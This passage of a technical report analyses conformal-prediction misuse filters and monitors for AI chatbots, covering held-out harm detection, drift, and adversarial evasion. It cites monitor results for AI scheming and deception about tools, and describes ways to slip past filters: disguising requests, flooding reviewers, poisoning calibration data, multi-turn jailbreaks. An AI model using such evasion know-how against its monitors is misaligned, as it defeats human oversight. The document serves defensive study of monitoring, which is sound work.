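Ganguly and colleagues attribute the HH-RLHF failure to the safe set, because the preferred replies contain a lot of profanity and are often nearly identical to the rejected ones. They conclude that T3 works when the safe examples represent safe use. That is plausible for HH-RLHF, but it can't explain the rest of the table, because the same safe set produced an AUROC of 0.96 or more on AdvBench and 0.58 to 0.68 on XSTest. The appendix also lists HH-RLHF as one of four equal sources for that safe set, while the main text names only the other three. If the appendix is right, T3 achieved its high toxicity scores with a safe set drawn partly from HH-RLHF, the same collection they blame for the failure.

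A simpler explanation is how far the outliers are from the training data. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, criticise OOD research on images for relying on distant outliers, such as industrial objects shown to a classifier of animals. They argue that near outliers, such as an unseen breed of animal, matter more because a classifier is more likely to misclassify them as a known class. With cars and similar vehicles as the known images, Forte's AUROC was 1.00 for cats and other felines but 0.91 for other vehicles such as fire engines and tow trucks. A harmful instruction is much closer to a set of assistant instructions than tweets full of slurs are.

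### Held-out failures and the choice of representation

The closest thing to a test with held-out harm categories concerns misbehaviour by AI assistants. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, point out that off-the-shelf filters have already been trained on vast safety datasets, so almost no known harm is new to them. They therefore trained their own filters on a restricted set of conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested the filters on those seven. They set the thresholds to allow false flags on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

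An ordinary filter, trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations, caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but only 38.8% of unfamiliar failures on average. Adding two out-of-distribution detectors raised that average to 45.7%. One measured Mahalanobis distance, and the other measured how unlikely each conversation was under a language model trained on safe ones. Detection of jailbreaks rose from 46% to 70%, and detection of scheming from 37% to 51%. For insecure code and two kinds of deception about software tools, detection stayed below 3% with or without the detectors.

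Feng and colleagues also translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The filter with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them but caught only 1.8% of the insecure code, so it reacted far more to an unfamiliar language than to a dangerous but less conspicuous change. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's safe examples cut the false flag rate to 7.6% without reducing average detection. Once operators notice a harmless kind of novelty, they can correct for it with a few examples.

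Whether a text looks unusual depends on how it is represented as numbers. Ganguly and colleagues cite earlier work in which pre-trained language models grouped texts from the same domain into clean clusters. Fine-tuning a model for a particular task broke the clusters apart and left gaps where outliers could go unnoticed. T3 uses general-purpose encoders for this reason.

Feng and colleagues found that adding Mahalanobis distance to the filter helped more when they measured it in the filter's own fine-tuned activations than in a pre-trained model. Average detection was 44.8% with the fine-tuned activations and 39.4%, barely better than the filter alone, with the pre-trained model. They suggest that training to separate safe from unsafe text produces a richer representation of the difference.

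The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of outlier. A general-purpose encoder organises text largely by subject and style, which helps to detect text from another domain. A fine-tuned filter emphasises whatever separated safe from unsafe text in training, and Feng and colleagues note that it can lose distinctions that were not used for that. Their detector helped most with failures whose activations were far from the line along which familiar conversations ranged from safe to unsafe.

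Neither kind of representation looks ideal for detecting a ghost message. A general-purpose encoder would probably place it near letters of condolence. Fine-tuning a filter on fraud and self-harm would not train it to represent whether a widow had asked for a message in her husband's voice. If the prompt omits that fact, no representation can recover it, and the ceiling on detection applies.

Using a larger encoder does not reliably help either. Ganguly and colleagues compared T3 with older methods using encoders of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. T3 still outperformed the older methods, but it did worse than it had with the small encoders. On OffensEval, one of the toxicity sets, the version with a support vector machine missed about 40% of harmful text, up from 2%. A developer would have to test each representation rather than assume that a stronger language model makes a better detector.

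### The missing experiment

Developers already have the methods and much of the data to test this directly. For example, WildGuardMix contains both safe and harmful prompts, and the BELLS-O benchmark sorts its prompts by harm category.

1. **Take benign and harmful text from one source.** The best source would be prompts sent to one chatbot over the same few weeks and labelled by the same reviewers. Each harm category also needs benign look-alikes. For fraud, these could be genuine questions about bank transfers and refunds.
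2. **Hold out one harm category at a time.** Remove it from the training data, the calibration set and the benign class, along with messages that belong to both it and another category. Fine-tune any encoder only after this step. Feng and colleagues checked for leaks by having a language model inspect samples of the training data, and the same check would work here.
3. **Fix α in advance.** Set every threshold by rank, at error levels of 1% and 5%, without using the held-out category.
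4. **Compare methods on the same embeddings.** Include density-level regions, BCOPS, GPS and T3's score, and repeat the test with pre-trained and fine-tuned encoders. Score T3 on single texts as well as batches. For BCOPS and GPS, vary the held-out harm's share of the unlabelled data from 5% down to zero.
5. **Report every outcome.** For each held-out category, give the shares that receive the empty set, only benign, only known harms, or benign together with a known harm. Give the same figures for the look-alikes, and report class-conditional coverage for every known category.

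Comparing the held-out harm with its look-alikes, harmless prompts on the same subject, would show whether the filter responds to the harm or to the subject. Benign coverage alone would not show this. Suppose the held-out category is fraud and the error level is 5%. If 60% of fraud prompts and 8% of the look-alikes get the empty set, the filter is responding to something specific to fraud. If the figure for the look-alikes is instead 55%, it is responding to talk of money.

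Each held-out category would need a few hundred examples. With about 400, the margin of error on a detection rate is at most 5 percentage points. The HILL test had 46 harmful prompts, and two misses among them are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 15%. Detection rates averaged across categories would also be misleading. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the average of 45.7% combined a failure type that the filter caught 90% of the time with three that it almost never caught.

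Even this experiment would use known harms as stand-ins for unknown ones. Fraud and self-harm are on category lists because people noticed them, and harms that nobody has noticed yet may be harder to detect than any category a developer could hold out.

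## Changing inputs: which shifts the guarantee survives

A filter that detects held-out harms on today's traffic will face different traffic next month. Class-conditional coverage is unaffected if fraud only becomes more common, but it can fall if fraud prompts start to read differently. The size of the drop depends on how much the prompts have changed.

### More fraud, but the same kind of fraud

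A calibrated filter keeps category k when the input's score s_k(x) reaches the threshold t_k, so the coverage of category k is

P(s_k(X) ≥ t_k | Y = k)

This probability depends only on the threshold, which the developer sets from category k's own calibration examples, and the distribution of inputs within category k. Neither depends on the category's share of traffic, P(Y = k). If fraud grows from 3% to 30% of traffic and fraud prompts otherwise stay the same, coverage doesn't change for fraud or any other category.

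Total coverage can change with the mix of traffic because it is an average weighted by each category's share. For example, a filter with one shared threshold might cover 97% of benign prompts and 57% of fraud. When fraud is 5% of traffic, total coverage is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57% = 95%. It falls to 89% when fraud reaches 20% of traffic, and to 77% at 50%. With separate thresholds that cover 95% of each category, total coverage stays at 95% whatever the mix.

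Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, simulated label shift with three classes whose shares moved from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Over 1,000 runs, ordinary conformal sets fell short of their overall coverage target. Weighting each calibration example by its class's new share divided by its old share restored coverage. Developers can estimate those ratios from unlabelled traffic, but only if no new class has appeared in it. They don't need the ratios if they set a separate threshold for each class.

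The protection applies only to the categories the developer calibrated, not to subgroups within them. Suppose coding questions are 10% of benign traffic and keep the benign label 77% of the time, while other benign prompts keep it 97% of the time. Benign coverage is then 95%. If coding questions grow to 40% of benign traffic, coverage drops to 89%, even though neither kind of prompt has changed.

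### Change inside a category

New slang, a new language, a product launch, or a switch from chat messages to agent transcripts (logs of an AI system's actions and tool calls) all change what a category contains. P_k is the distribution of category k at calibration, Q_k is its distribution now, and d_k is the total variation distance between them.

Once the thresholds are set, the acceptance region A_k is a fixed set of inputs. No event can differ in probability by more than d_k between the two distributions, so

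Q_k(A_k) ≥ P_k(A_k) − d_k

Averaged over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, P_k(A_k) is at least 1 − α. Therefore, as long as new inputs are independent of the calibration examples,

coverage of category k now ≥ 1 − α − d_k

If a share λ of the category is of a new kind and the rest is unchanged, d_k is at most λ. Say a chatbot gains a calendar feature, and agent transcripts become 5% of benign traffic. At an error level of 1%, benign coverage must still be at least 94%. If the filter drops the benign label from 60% of the agent transcripts and 1% of other benign traffic, coverage is about 96%. The bound is lower because it allows for the filter dropping the label from every agent transcript.

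Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound and show that the distance can be measured on the scores instead of the raw inputs. This distance can be much smaller, because changes in features that don't affect the score do not add to it.

Real shifts can greatly weaken the guarantee. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) set a separate threshold for each category on old data, aiming for 90% coverage, and then tested on new data. The first two rows and the last concern recognising human actions in recordings, and the others concern images.

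| Change | Categories | Total coverage | Worst category | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New camera angle | 60 | 92.8% | 87.5% | 5.21 |
| New people | 60 | 88.1% | 77.2% | 4.74 |
| Clip art to realistic images | 65 | 97.4% | 86.4% | 3.31 |
| Corrupted images | 100 | 82.4% | 66.9% | 3.61 |
| Sketches to realistic images | 345 | 94.5% | 61.7% | 13.93 |
| Different dataset and sensor | 5 | 49.4% | 0.1% | 0.75 |

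When only the category shares changed, coverage stayed close to the target for every category. In the sketch row, total coverage was above target, but for one category the prediction set left out the correct label almost 40% of the time.

### Floods of flags and missing labels

The last row also shows that drift can cause false anomaly flags. An average set size of 0.75 means that at least a quarter of the sets were empty, even though every recording belonged to a known category. Drift in benign traffic would be worse for a misuse filter because the volume of benign traffic is so large. In the calendar example, drift raises the number of benign prompts that lose their label from 10,000 to 39,500 per million, and most of them might get the empty set. A handful of ghost messages would be hard to find among them.

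Drift in a known harm has the opposite effect if the harm moves towards benign traffic. In the earlier bell-curve example with central regions, benign inputs centre on 0 and fraud on 6. If the centre of fraud moves to 5, 83% of fraud inputs still get the label "fraud" and nearly all the rest get the empty set, so a reviewer may notice. If it moves to 2, only 2% get the label "fraud", about 50% get the empty set, and 48% get the single label "benign" and pass the filter.

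An operator cannot tell from an empty set which of these things has happened. In the same example, benign traffic that drifted to a centre of 1 would get the empty set as often as a novel harm centred there, because the inputs would have the same distribution.

More unlabelled traffic would not help. A cluster of unfamiliar agent transcripts looks the same whether it is harmless or a new type of harm, so the filter has to treat both cases alike. Han and colleagues prove a related result for known categories. Without an assumption about how the data changed, any rule that maintains coverage using only old labels and unlabelled new inputs must sometimes return larger sets than necessary.

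Somebody therefore has to read some of the flagged inputs. They may not need to read many, as the 20 Swahili conversations in Feng and colleagues' test suggest.

### Weighting old examples by a density ratio

One repair gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble current traffic. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each example by w(x), the density of x in new traffic divided by its density in old traffic. In the notation used for p-values earlier, the weighted version is

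p_k = (w(x) + total weight of examples scoring as low or lower) / (w(x) + total weight of all examples)

In a test of predicting aerofoil noise, ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% with one. Using the true weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

The method guarantees coverage over all categories combined, but a developer can also get coverage for each category by running the method within each one, using the same weights. This works if the probability of each label given the input, p(k | x), has not changed, as the method already assumes. By Bayes' rule, the density ratio within category k is then w(x) times a constant, which cancels in the formula above.

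The assumption fails if a policy changes, or if a new harm appears among inputs that used to be benign. The ratio is also hard to estimate for text. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) note that similar wording is often a poor guide to what makes a language model reliable. They get better scores from a model's internal activations, but do not claim that this restores the guarantee when the subject matter changes.

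Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is commonly calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 90 examples have a weight of 0.5 and ten have a weight of 5.5, the effective sample size is about 31 rather than 100. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which the ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere. Bounds that scale with the largest ratio treat that calibration set as about 21 times smaller.

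The weighting causes a more serious problem for anomaly detection, because w(x) appears in the numerator of p_k. With 99 fraud examples whose weights add up to 99 and an error level of 5%, any input with w(x) above about 5.2 keeps the fraud label, however low its score. A ghost message would have a very high w(x) if such requests were very rare when the developer collected the calibration data. The weighting protects coverage by adding labels to inputs that have become more common, so it can suppress the anomaly flag for a new harm that is growing.

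### Favouring recent examples

Barber and colleagues weight the calibration examples in advance, without regard to their content. The latest example might get a weight of ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, with ρ slightly below 1. This method needs no density ratio and no assumption that p(k | x) is constant. If there is no drift, the full guarantee still holds. If there is drift and the examples are independent, coverage falls by at most twice the weighted average of the distances between each old example's distribution and the current one.

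A developer can apply this within each category to get separate bounds, but needs a steady supply of recent labelled examples. Suppose a category's distribution shifts by a total variation distance of 0.001 with each new example. With a long history, the maximum loss is 0.002ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 19.8 percentage points for ρ = 0.99 and 3.8 points for ρ = 0.95.

If older examples lost weight too quickly, the filter could never flag an anomaly. The weights add up to at most ρ/(1 − ρ), so the smallest possible p-value is 1 − ρ, and the filter can drop a label only if 1 − ρ is no greater than the error level α. An error level of 5% therefore requires ρ to be at least 0.95, and 1% requires at least 0.99. At 0.95, about half of the weight falls on the latest 14 examples. In a category that gains one labelled example a week, those 14 cover more than three months, and the inputs may drift faster than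 that.

### Adjusting the error level as labels come back

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the error level after each prediction:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − err)

Here err is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working error level by 0.00475, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.00025, so the level stays steady overall when one set in 20 misses.

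The long-run miss rate approaches α with no assumption about the data. Starting from 0.05, the gap after T labelled predictions is at most 191/T, so guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes 19,100 labelled predictions. The published guarantee covers all inputs together, but its proof is simple arithmetic on the sequence of misses, so it also works for a separate error level in each category, updated only when that category's true label comes back. Getting 19,100 labels for a category that makes up 0.1% of traffic would mean reviewing about 19 million random messages.

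Misuse filters rarely get such feedback. If a fraud prompt passes as benign and nobody reviews it, the update does not account for the miss. Reviewing only flagged inputs would give a biased sample.

Long-run average coverage is also a weak guarantee. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) explains that coverage at each point in time requires some assumption about the data, so researchers settle for the average. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) adds that correct long-run coverage doesn't ensure informative sets. For example, a filter could return every category for a random 95% of messages and the empty set for the rest. It would have 95% long-run coverage in every category, but its anomaly flags would be unrelated to what the messages contained.

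Online adjustment works best when change is gradual. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, used a version of it to decide when a language model should withhold an answer. Under gradual change over time, it cut the rate of missed risk targets from 60% to 4%. After abrupt switches between datasets, both a fixed threshold and the adjusted one missed the target in 14 of 16 cases, at all seven step sizes tested.

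### Paying for new labels

The most direct fix is to label a fresh sample and use it to recompute each category's threshold. This restores class-conditional coverage whatever the change was, provided the traffic doesn't shift again. Han and colleagues give a version whose guarantee holds for every category at once with a chosen confidence. With 12 categories, an error level of 5% and 95% confidence, their formula requires at least 121 new examples per category before every threshold can exclude anything. For a category that makes up 0.1% of traffic, collecting that many examples by random sampling would take about 121,000 messages.

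Two other methods need fewer labels but give up the guarantee for each category. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by fraud tactics that keep evolving. Its method uses a small labelled sample to train a second model that predicts where the old classifier will fail. It guarantees overall coverage, or coverage for groups defined by the second model's predictions.

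*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recalibrates without new human labels, using the labels that the classifier itself assigns to new inputs. It bounds the loss of coverage when change within each class is limited. In a misuse filter, this procedure would give every message of an unseen harm type a known label, probably "benign", and then recalibrate as if that label were correct.

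### Guard models in new formats and under new rules

Recent tests of guard models, language models trained as misuse filters, show how much the input format can change. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on agent transcripts and on policies supplied with the input. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

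| Model | Agent transcripts | Policy violations | User-defined policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

On four ordinary prompt benchmarks, the same Qwen3Guard model scored between 75 and 85. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was also much larger on agent transcripts, at 49 percentage points compared with 4 to 8 on prompts. A threshold calibrated on prompt scores would probably be badly wrong for transcripts.

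The benchmarks differ in their cases as well as their formats, so some of the drop may reflect harder cases. UniGuard is the same Qwen3Guard model trained further on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, including conversations and agent transcripts. But this training raised the model's score on agent transcripts from 9.8 to 66.4 and changed its scores on ordinary prompts and replies by at most about one point, so much of the original failure seems to come from the format.

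Models have more trouble adapting to a change of rules if it conflicts with their earlier training. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models four sets of moderation rules and 2,000 texts. Of the violations that GPT-4.1 reported, 72% were real under rules for shopping reviews, which forbid all insults, and 51% were real under rules for live esports chat, which allow most insults. Part of this drop is expected because fewer texts break the looser rules, so false alarms make up a larger share of reports. Dong and colleagues also suggest that the models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them. Adding two worked examples to the instructions raised the average F1 by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

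For a set-valued filter, a rule change moves messages between categories, so the drift bound applies. If newly permitted insults make up 20% of benign traffic, benign coverage could fall by as much as 20 percentage points. The developer can restore coverage without retraining by relabelling the calibration set under the new rules and resetting the thresholds. But if insults still score as untypical of benign text, the benign region has to grow until it includes most of them, and it may then include new harms too.

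## Adversarial inputs: when users try to look ordinary

Drift is unintentional, but a fraudster who studies a filter can keep changing a prompt until the filter lets it through. The drift bound still holds, but it helps little when somebody chooses inputs to make the distance d_k as large as possible.

At an error level of 5%, class-conditional coverage allows up to one fraud prompt in 20 to lose its fraud label. If each rewrite had an independent 5% chance of losing the label, a fraudster who tried 20 rewrites would have a 64% chance that at least one would lose it. The successful rewrite is not exchangeable with the calibration prompts, because the fraudster picked it after seeing how the filter treated the others.

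An attacker who knows the classifier's inner workings can do far more damage. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) took images from three standard collections and added noise designed to mislead the classifier but too faint for a person to notice. Coverage fell to 27%, 29% and 38%, against a target of 90%.

### Four attacks and the assumptions they break

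When a fraudster disguises a known harm as benign, for example by posing as a bank customer with a routine question, exchangeability fails within the fraud category. The filter may then miss far more than 5% of fraud. Coverage of the other categories stays the same.

A user can also disguise a new harm, for example by presenting a ghost message as an ordinary letter of condolence. This violates the extra assumptions that researchers make to estimate or guarantee detection, such as a gap between novel and known inputs. The coverage guarantee is unaffected because it never applied to the novel class. As disguised requests become indistinguishable from benign ones, the highest possible detection rate falls towards α.

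Users may also send harmless but very strange messages to keep reviewers busy, which breaks exchangeability within the benign class. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 ordinary benign messages a day and sets the error level at 1%, so it expects at most 1,000 false flags. If someone adds 2,000 deliberately strange messages, false flags can triple to 3,000, even though the added messages are only about 2% of traffic. Ordinary messages are still labelled benign as often as before, but reviewers are less likely to reach a message with an unseen type of harm.

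The last attack targets methods that learn from unlabelled traffic. BCOPS and GPS assume that recent traffic is a representative sample of what the filter will see, and someone who sends enough messages can distort that sample. Coverage still holds, but the detection rate may drop sharply.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, study a related attack on the labelled calibration data. They assume that an attacker can alter at most m examples, and they lower the threshold far enough to preserve coverage whichever examples those are. A simple version of this idea shows the cost. With 99 fraud examples and an error level of 5%, the filter normally drops the fraud label when no more than four examples score as low as the new input or lower. Each altered example can change that count by one. To allow for two of them, the filter should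 drop the label only when the count is two or less. To allow for five, it can never drop the label, so it can never return an empty set. In general, a category needs at least (m + 1)/α − 1 examples for the flag to remain possible. (Zargarbashi and colleagues can use a less strict threshold if each alteration is also small.)

Someone who wanted to hide a new harm would prefer to distort the calibration data in the opposite direction, by getting a few very strange messages into the calibration set labeled benign. The benign threshold would then fall and the benign region would grow. Coverage would rise, so a method that protects only coverage would not help.

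### Disguises that look strange

An unusual disguise can make a harmful request easier to detect. T3 flagged 44 of 46 harmful requests disguised as study questions, but the test could not separate the effect of the disguise from that of the harm.

Hechtlinger and colleagues tested their density-level regions on 200 altered photographs. Some alterations were meant to make a classifier give a particular wrong label, chosen at random. At an error level of 25%, one such attack put the chosen label in the prediction set for 13.5% of the images, and the true label remained in the set for 8%. At least 78.5% of the sets therefore contained neither label. A second such attack was more successful, putting the chosen label in 25.5% of the sets, while the true label remained in 43%. They explain that forcing a particular label requires larger changes, which push the image away from every category.

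Smaller alterations, meant only to cause some mistake, did not have this effect. The true label stayed in about 75% of the sets, as it should at that error level, but about 70% also contained the wrong label. The attacks were also designed to fool an ordinary classifier. An attacker who knew about the density-level regions could try to keep the altered image inside one of them, and Gendler and colleagues point out that the method has no guarantee against this.

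### Guaranteeing coverage after a small change

Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by limiting what the attacker can do. It starts with a perturbation set B(x), which contains every input that an attacker could turn x into. For images, this is usually every picture within a distance r of the original, where the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. The original input X must still be exchangeable with the calibration examples, but the filter sees only an altered version X̃. Applied to each category separately, the goal is

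P(k in C(X̃) | Y = k) ≥ 1 − α for every way of choosing X̃ from B(X)

Suppose no permitted change can lower the score for category k by more than M. The filter can then allow for the worst case by keeping the label whenever

s_k(X̃) ≥ t_k − M

If the original scores at least t_k, the altered version scores at least t_k − M and keeps its label. The original scores at least t_k with probability at least 1 − α, so the altered version keeps its label with at least that probability. Gendler and colleagues use a score that is higher for less typical inputs, so they add M to the threshold instead of subtracting it. Both adjustments enlarge the acceptance region.

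A neural network's score can change abruptly, which makes M hard to find. Gendler and colleagues therefore average the score over many copies of the input, each with added random noise of standard deviation σ. They convert this average to a position on a standard bell curve, and the result can change by at most M = r/σ. More noise lowers M but also makes the classifier less accurate. In their experiments, σ = 2r worked well, which gives M = 0.5.

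Most of the improvement in coverage under attack came from smoothing the scores with noise. With smoothed scores and the ordinary threshold, coverage was between 86.8% and 88.1% on the three datasets. Enlarging the threshold raised it to slightly above 90%. Both changes made the prediction sets larger.

The original guarantee applied to the exact average, which a developer can only estimate from a limited number of noisy copies. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that a version corrected for this estimation error often returned trivial sets, which contain every label and so never flag anything.

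Later methods reduced the cost. The 2024 method of Zargarbashi and colleagues uses the whole distribution of noisy scores instead of just the average, which gives smaller sets but takes about 10,000 copies of each input. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) gets similar sets from about 200. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), a single noisy copy is enough, because the method bounds the loss of coverage directly instead of bounding each score. With Gaussian noise,

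coverage under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. For 95% coverage and r/σ = 0.5, the bound is 87%. To guarantee 95% under attack, a developer has to calibrate for 98.4%, which means a working error level of 1.6%. At r/σ = 1, the working error level is 0.4%. The minimum number of calibration examples per category rises from 19 to 62 in the first case and 244 in the second.

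In the same study, Zargarbashi and colleagues also measured how much robustness enlarges the output. Their system marked the parts of street photographs that might show pedestrians, with a target of missing no more than 15% of the pedestrian area. Pedestrians filled 1.6% of the average image, while the ordinary method marked 18.9% and the robust method marked 25.2%.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) presents a faster way to check whether an attack could have changed a classifier's answer. The method needs one run of the model per image instead of 1,950, but it may wrongly approve up to a chosen share of inputs. It approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full check. The limit on wrong approvals is an average over all inputs, so the rate could be much higher for a rare harm category.

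### What counts as a small change to a text

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) reviews six robust methods and finds that all of them bound how far an attacker can shift the score. Such a bound is useful only if the perturbation set includes the changes attackers really make. For images, a reasonable set is everything within a small distance of the original, because faint noise doesn't change what a picture shows, but there is no equally natural set for text.

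Some researchers limit attackers to swapping words. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets an attacker replace every word with a similar one. When the attacker chose the worst swaps for film reviews, an ordinarily trained model correctly classified 8% of them as positive or negative, while a model trained for robustness correctly classified 75%. *SAFER* (2020) uses a fixed table of synonyms and limits how many words can change. Even with such limits, a developer can't check every version one by one, because twenty words with five options each give about 95 trillion texts. The 2026 paper by Zargarbashi and colleagues mentions another kind of perturbation set, in which the attacker inserts or deletes tokens (words or parts of words).

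A paraphrase can fall outside all of these sets. "Write a text to Mum in Dad's voice" and "Draft something he might have sent her" could be the same request but share no words. A one-word change can also turn a permitted request into a prohibited one. If the platform allows people to request such messages for themselves, "Write a text to me in Dad's voice" is benign, while the version addressed to Mum is a ghost message. Sets large enough to include most paraphrases would therefore also include many texts from other categories, and would overlap almost everywhere.

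Measuring distance between embeddings would not solve the problem. A developer could guarantee coverage for every embedding within a distance r, but would not know whether every paraphrase stays within that distance. Leaving out the purpose of a request, or spreading the request over several messages, is also not a small change by any of these measures.

### Robust coverage leaves fewer empty sets

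The earlier bell-curve example shows the drawback of robustness. Benign inputs follow N(0,1), fraud follows N(6,1), and their central regions run from −1.96 to 1.96 and from 4.04 to 7.96. Suppose an attacker can move any input by up to r. Robust coverage then requires extending each region by r at both ends, which shrinks the gap between them from 2.08 to 2.08 − 2r.

In this table, the attacker moves each fraud input in whichever direction is more likely to remove its label. Inputs from the new harm follow N(3,1) and are undisguised.

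| r | Fraud keeping its label: original regions | Fraud keeping its label: enlarged regions | New harm flagged: original regions | New harm flagged: enlarged regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 95% | 70% | 41% |
| 1 | 66% | 95% | 70% | 3% |

At r = 1, robustness prevents 29% of fraud inputs from losing their label, but it also removes the flag from almost all of the new harm. This happens because the regions enlarged to protect other categories now contain the unchanged new-harm inputs.

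The filter catches less of the new harm if users also disguise it. When they can move each input by 0.5 towards the nearest region, the filter flags 41% of the new harm with the original regions and 3% with the enlarged ones. Disguising the inputs and enlarging the regions both narrow the gap between the new harm and the nearest region.

Even a fraud input that keeps its fraud label may still get through. At r = 1.5, the benign region reaches 3.46 and the fraud region starts at 2.54. A fraud input that the attacker has moved to 3 gets both labels, so whether it is blocked depends on the operator's policy for ambiguous inputs.

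An operator could reduce this drawback by enlarging only the harm regions, since ordinary users have no reason to disguise benign requests. In the example with r = 1, the filter would flag 37% of the new harm, label 48% as fraud and let 15% pass as benign, compared with about 48% passing as benign when both regions are enlarged. Enlarging only the harm regions is clearly better for blocking, although much of the new harm would reach reviewers mislabeled as fraud.

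### Conf-Guard and attacks spread over a conversation

Another approach is to calibrate on attacks themselves. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, do this for conversations in which a user works towards a jailbreak over several messages. Their system scores the conversation after each turn and halts it if the score falls to a threshold or below. To set the threshold, they use malicious conversations with labels that show when each jailbreak occurs. For a new malicious conversation, the guarantee is

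P(the system halts before showing a jailbroken reply) ≥ γ

This is class-conditional coverage for a single class, malicious conversations, with γ in place of 1 − α. It limits the share of attacks that succeed, but not how many benign conversations the system halts.

Exchangeability has to hold between conversations, but not between the turns within one. The guarantee therefore still holds if an attacker adapts from one message to the next, provided that the calibration attackers did the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest producing the calibration data by hiring randomly selected red teams, which are groups that attack a system to test it. Real attackers would have to resemble those teams. Real attackers would also see when Conf-Guard halts them and could start a new conversation, and the guarantee limits successes per conversation, not per attacker.

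Zhang and colleagues report that the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, and they tested sets as small as five conversations. But with fewer than 19 conversations and γ = 95%, their formula has no finite threshold, so the system would halt every conversation at the start.

Tests on 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting showed no violation of the guarantee when calibration and test attacks came from the same source. The system's usefulness varied much more. With false refusals held to 5% of benign conversations, 3.8% of attacks written by GPT-4.1 succeeded against GPT-5 with its normal safety behaviour. When people wrote the attacks and the target was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to be compliant, 47.2% succeeded. The best existing classifier let through 5.8% and 56.2% in the same two tests. At the setting used for the human-written attacks, γ was only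 44.5%.

One of Conf-Guard's scores measures how far a message is from its five nearest neighbours in a set of benign messages, so it directly tests whether disguised attacks look unusual. Applied to users' prompts alone, with the same 5% limit on false refusals, this score supported a γ of 81.5% for attacks by GPT-4.1, 59.5% for attacks by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 25% for attacks by people. The result for human attacks may be lower because they were better disguised. It may also be lower because the benign conversations in that test came from real users, whose messages are probably more varied than the synthetic ones in the other tests. That variety would make any attack harder to pick out. Both explanations would apply to a public chatbot.

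Zhang and colleagues also calibrated on ten attack strategies and tested on three others. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, including when the underlying classifier was Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small model that reads only prompts. The overall result is encouraging for known harms in a new disguise, although the three test strategies build up gradually over a conversation, as do some of the ten used for calibration. The experiment held out attack strategies, not categories of harm, so it doesn't measure how Conf-Guard would handle a ghost message.

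## False alarms, rare harms and the review queue

Nearly all of a filter's anomaly flags may be false alarms, even if it meets its coverage target and detects most instances of a new harm. If the harm is rare enough, wrongly flagging even a small share of benign traffic produces far more flags than the harm does.

Suppose a filter screens a million prompts, of which 100 are ghost messages and the rest are benign. It detects 60% of the ghost messages and wrongly flags 1% of the benign prompts, the most its error level allows. It raises 60 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so about 0.6% of its flags are correct. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need about 168 hours to find the 60 ghost messages.

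In general, if ε is the harm's share of traffic, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate,

share of flags that are right = εd / (εd + (1 − ε)f)

Perfect detection would only raise the share of correct flags from 0.6% to 1%, so reducing false flags matters far more. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-flag rate must fall to about 0.006%. Under the rule for minimum calibration size, a rate that low requires about 16,700 benign examples.

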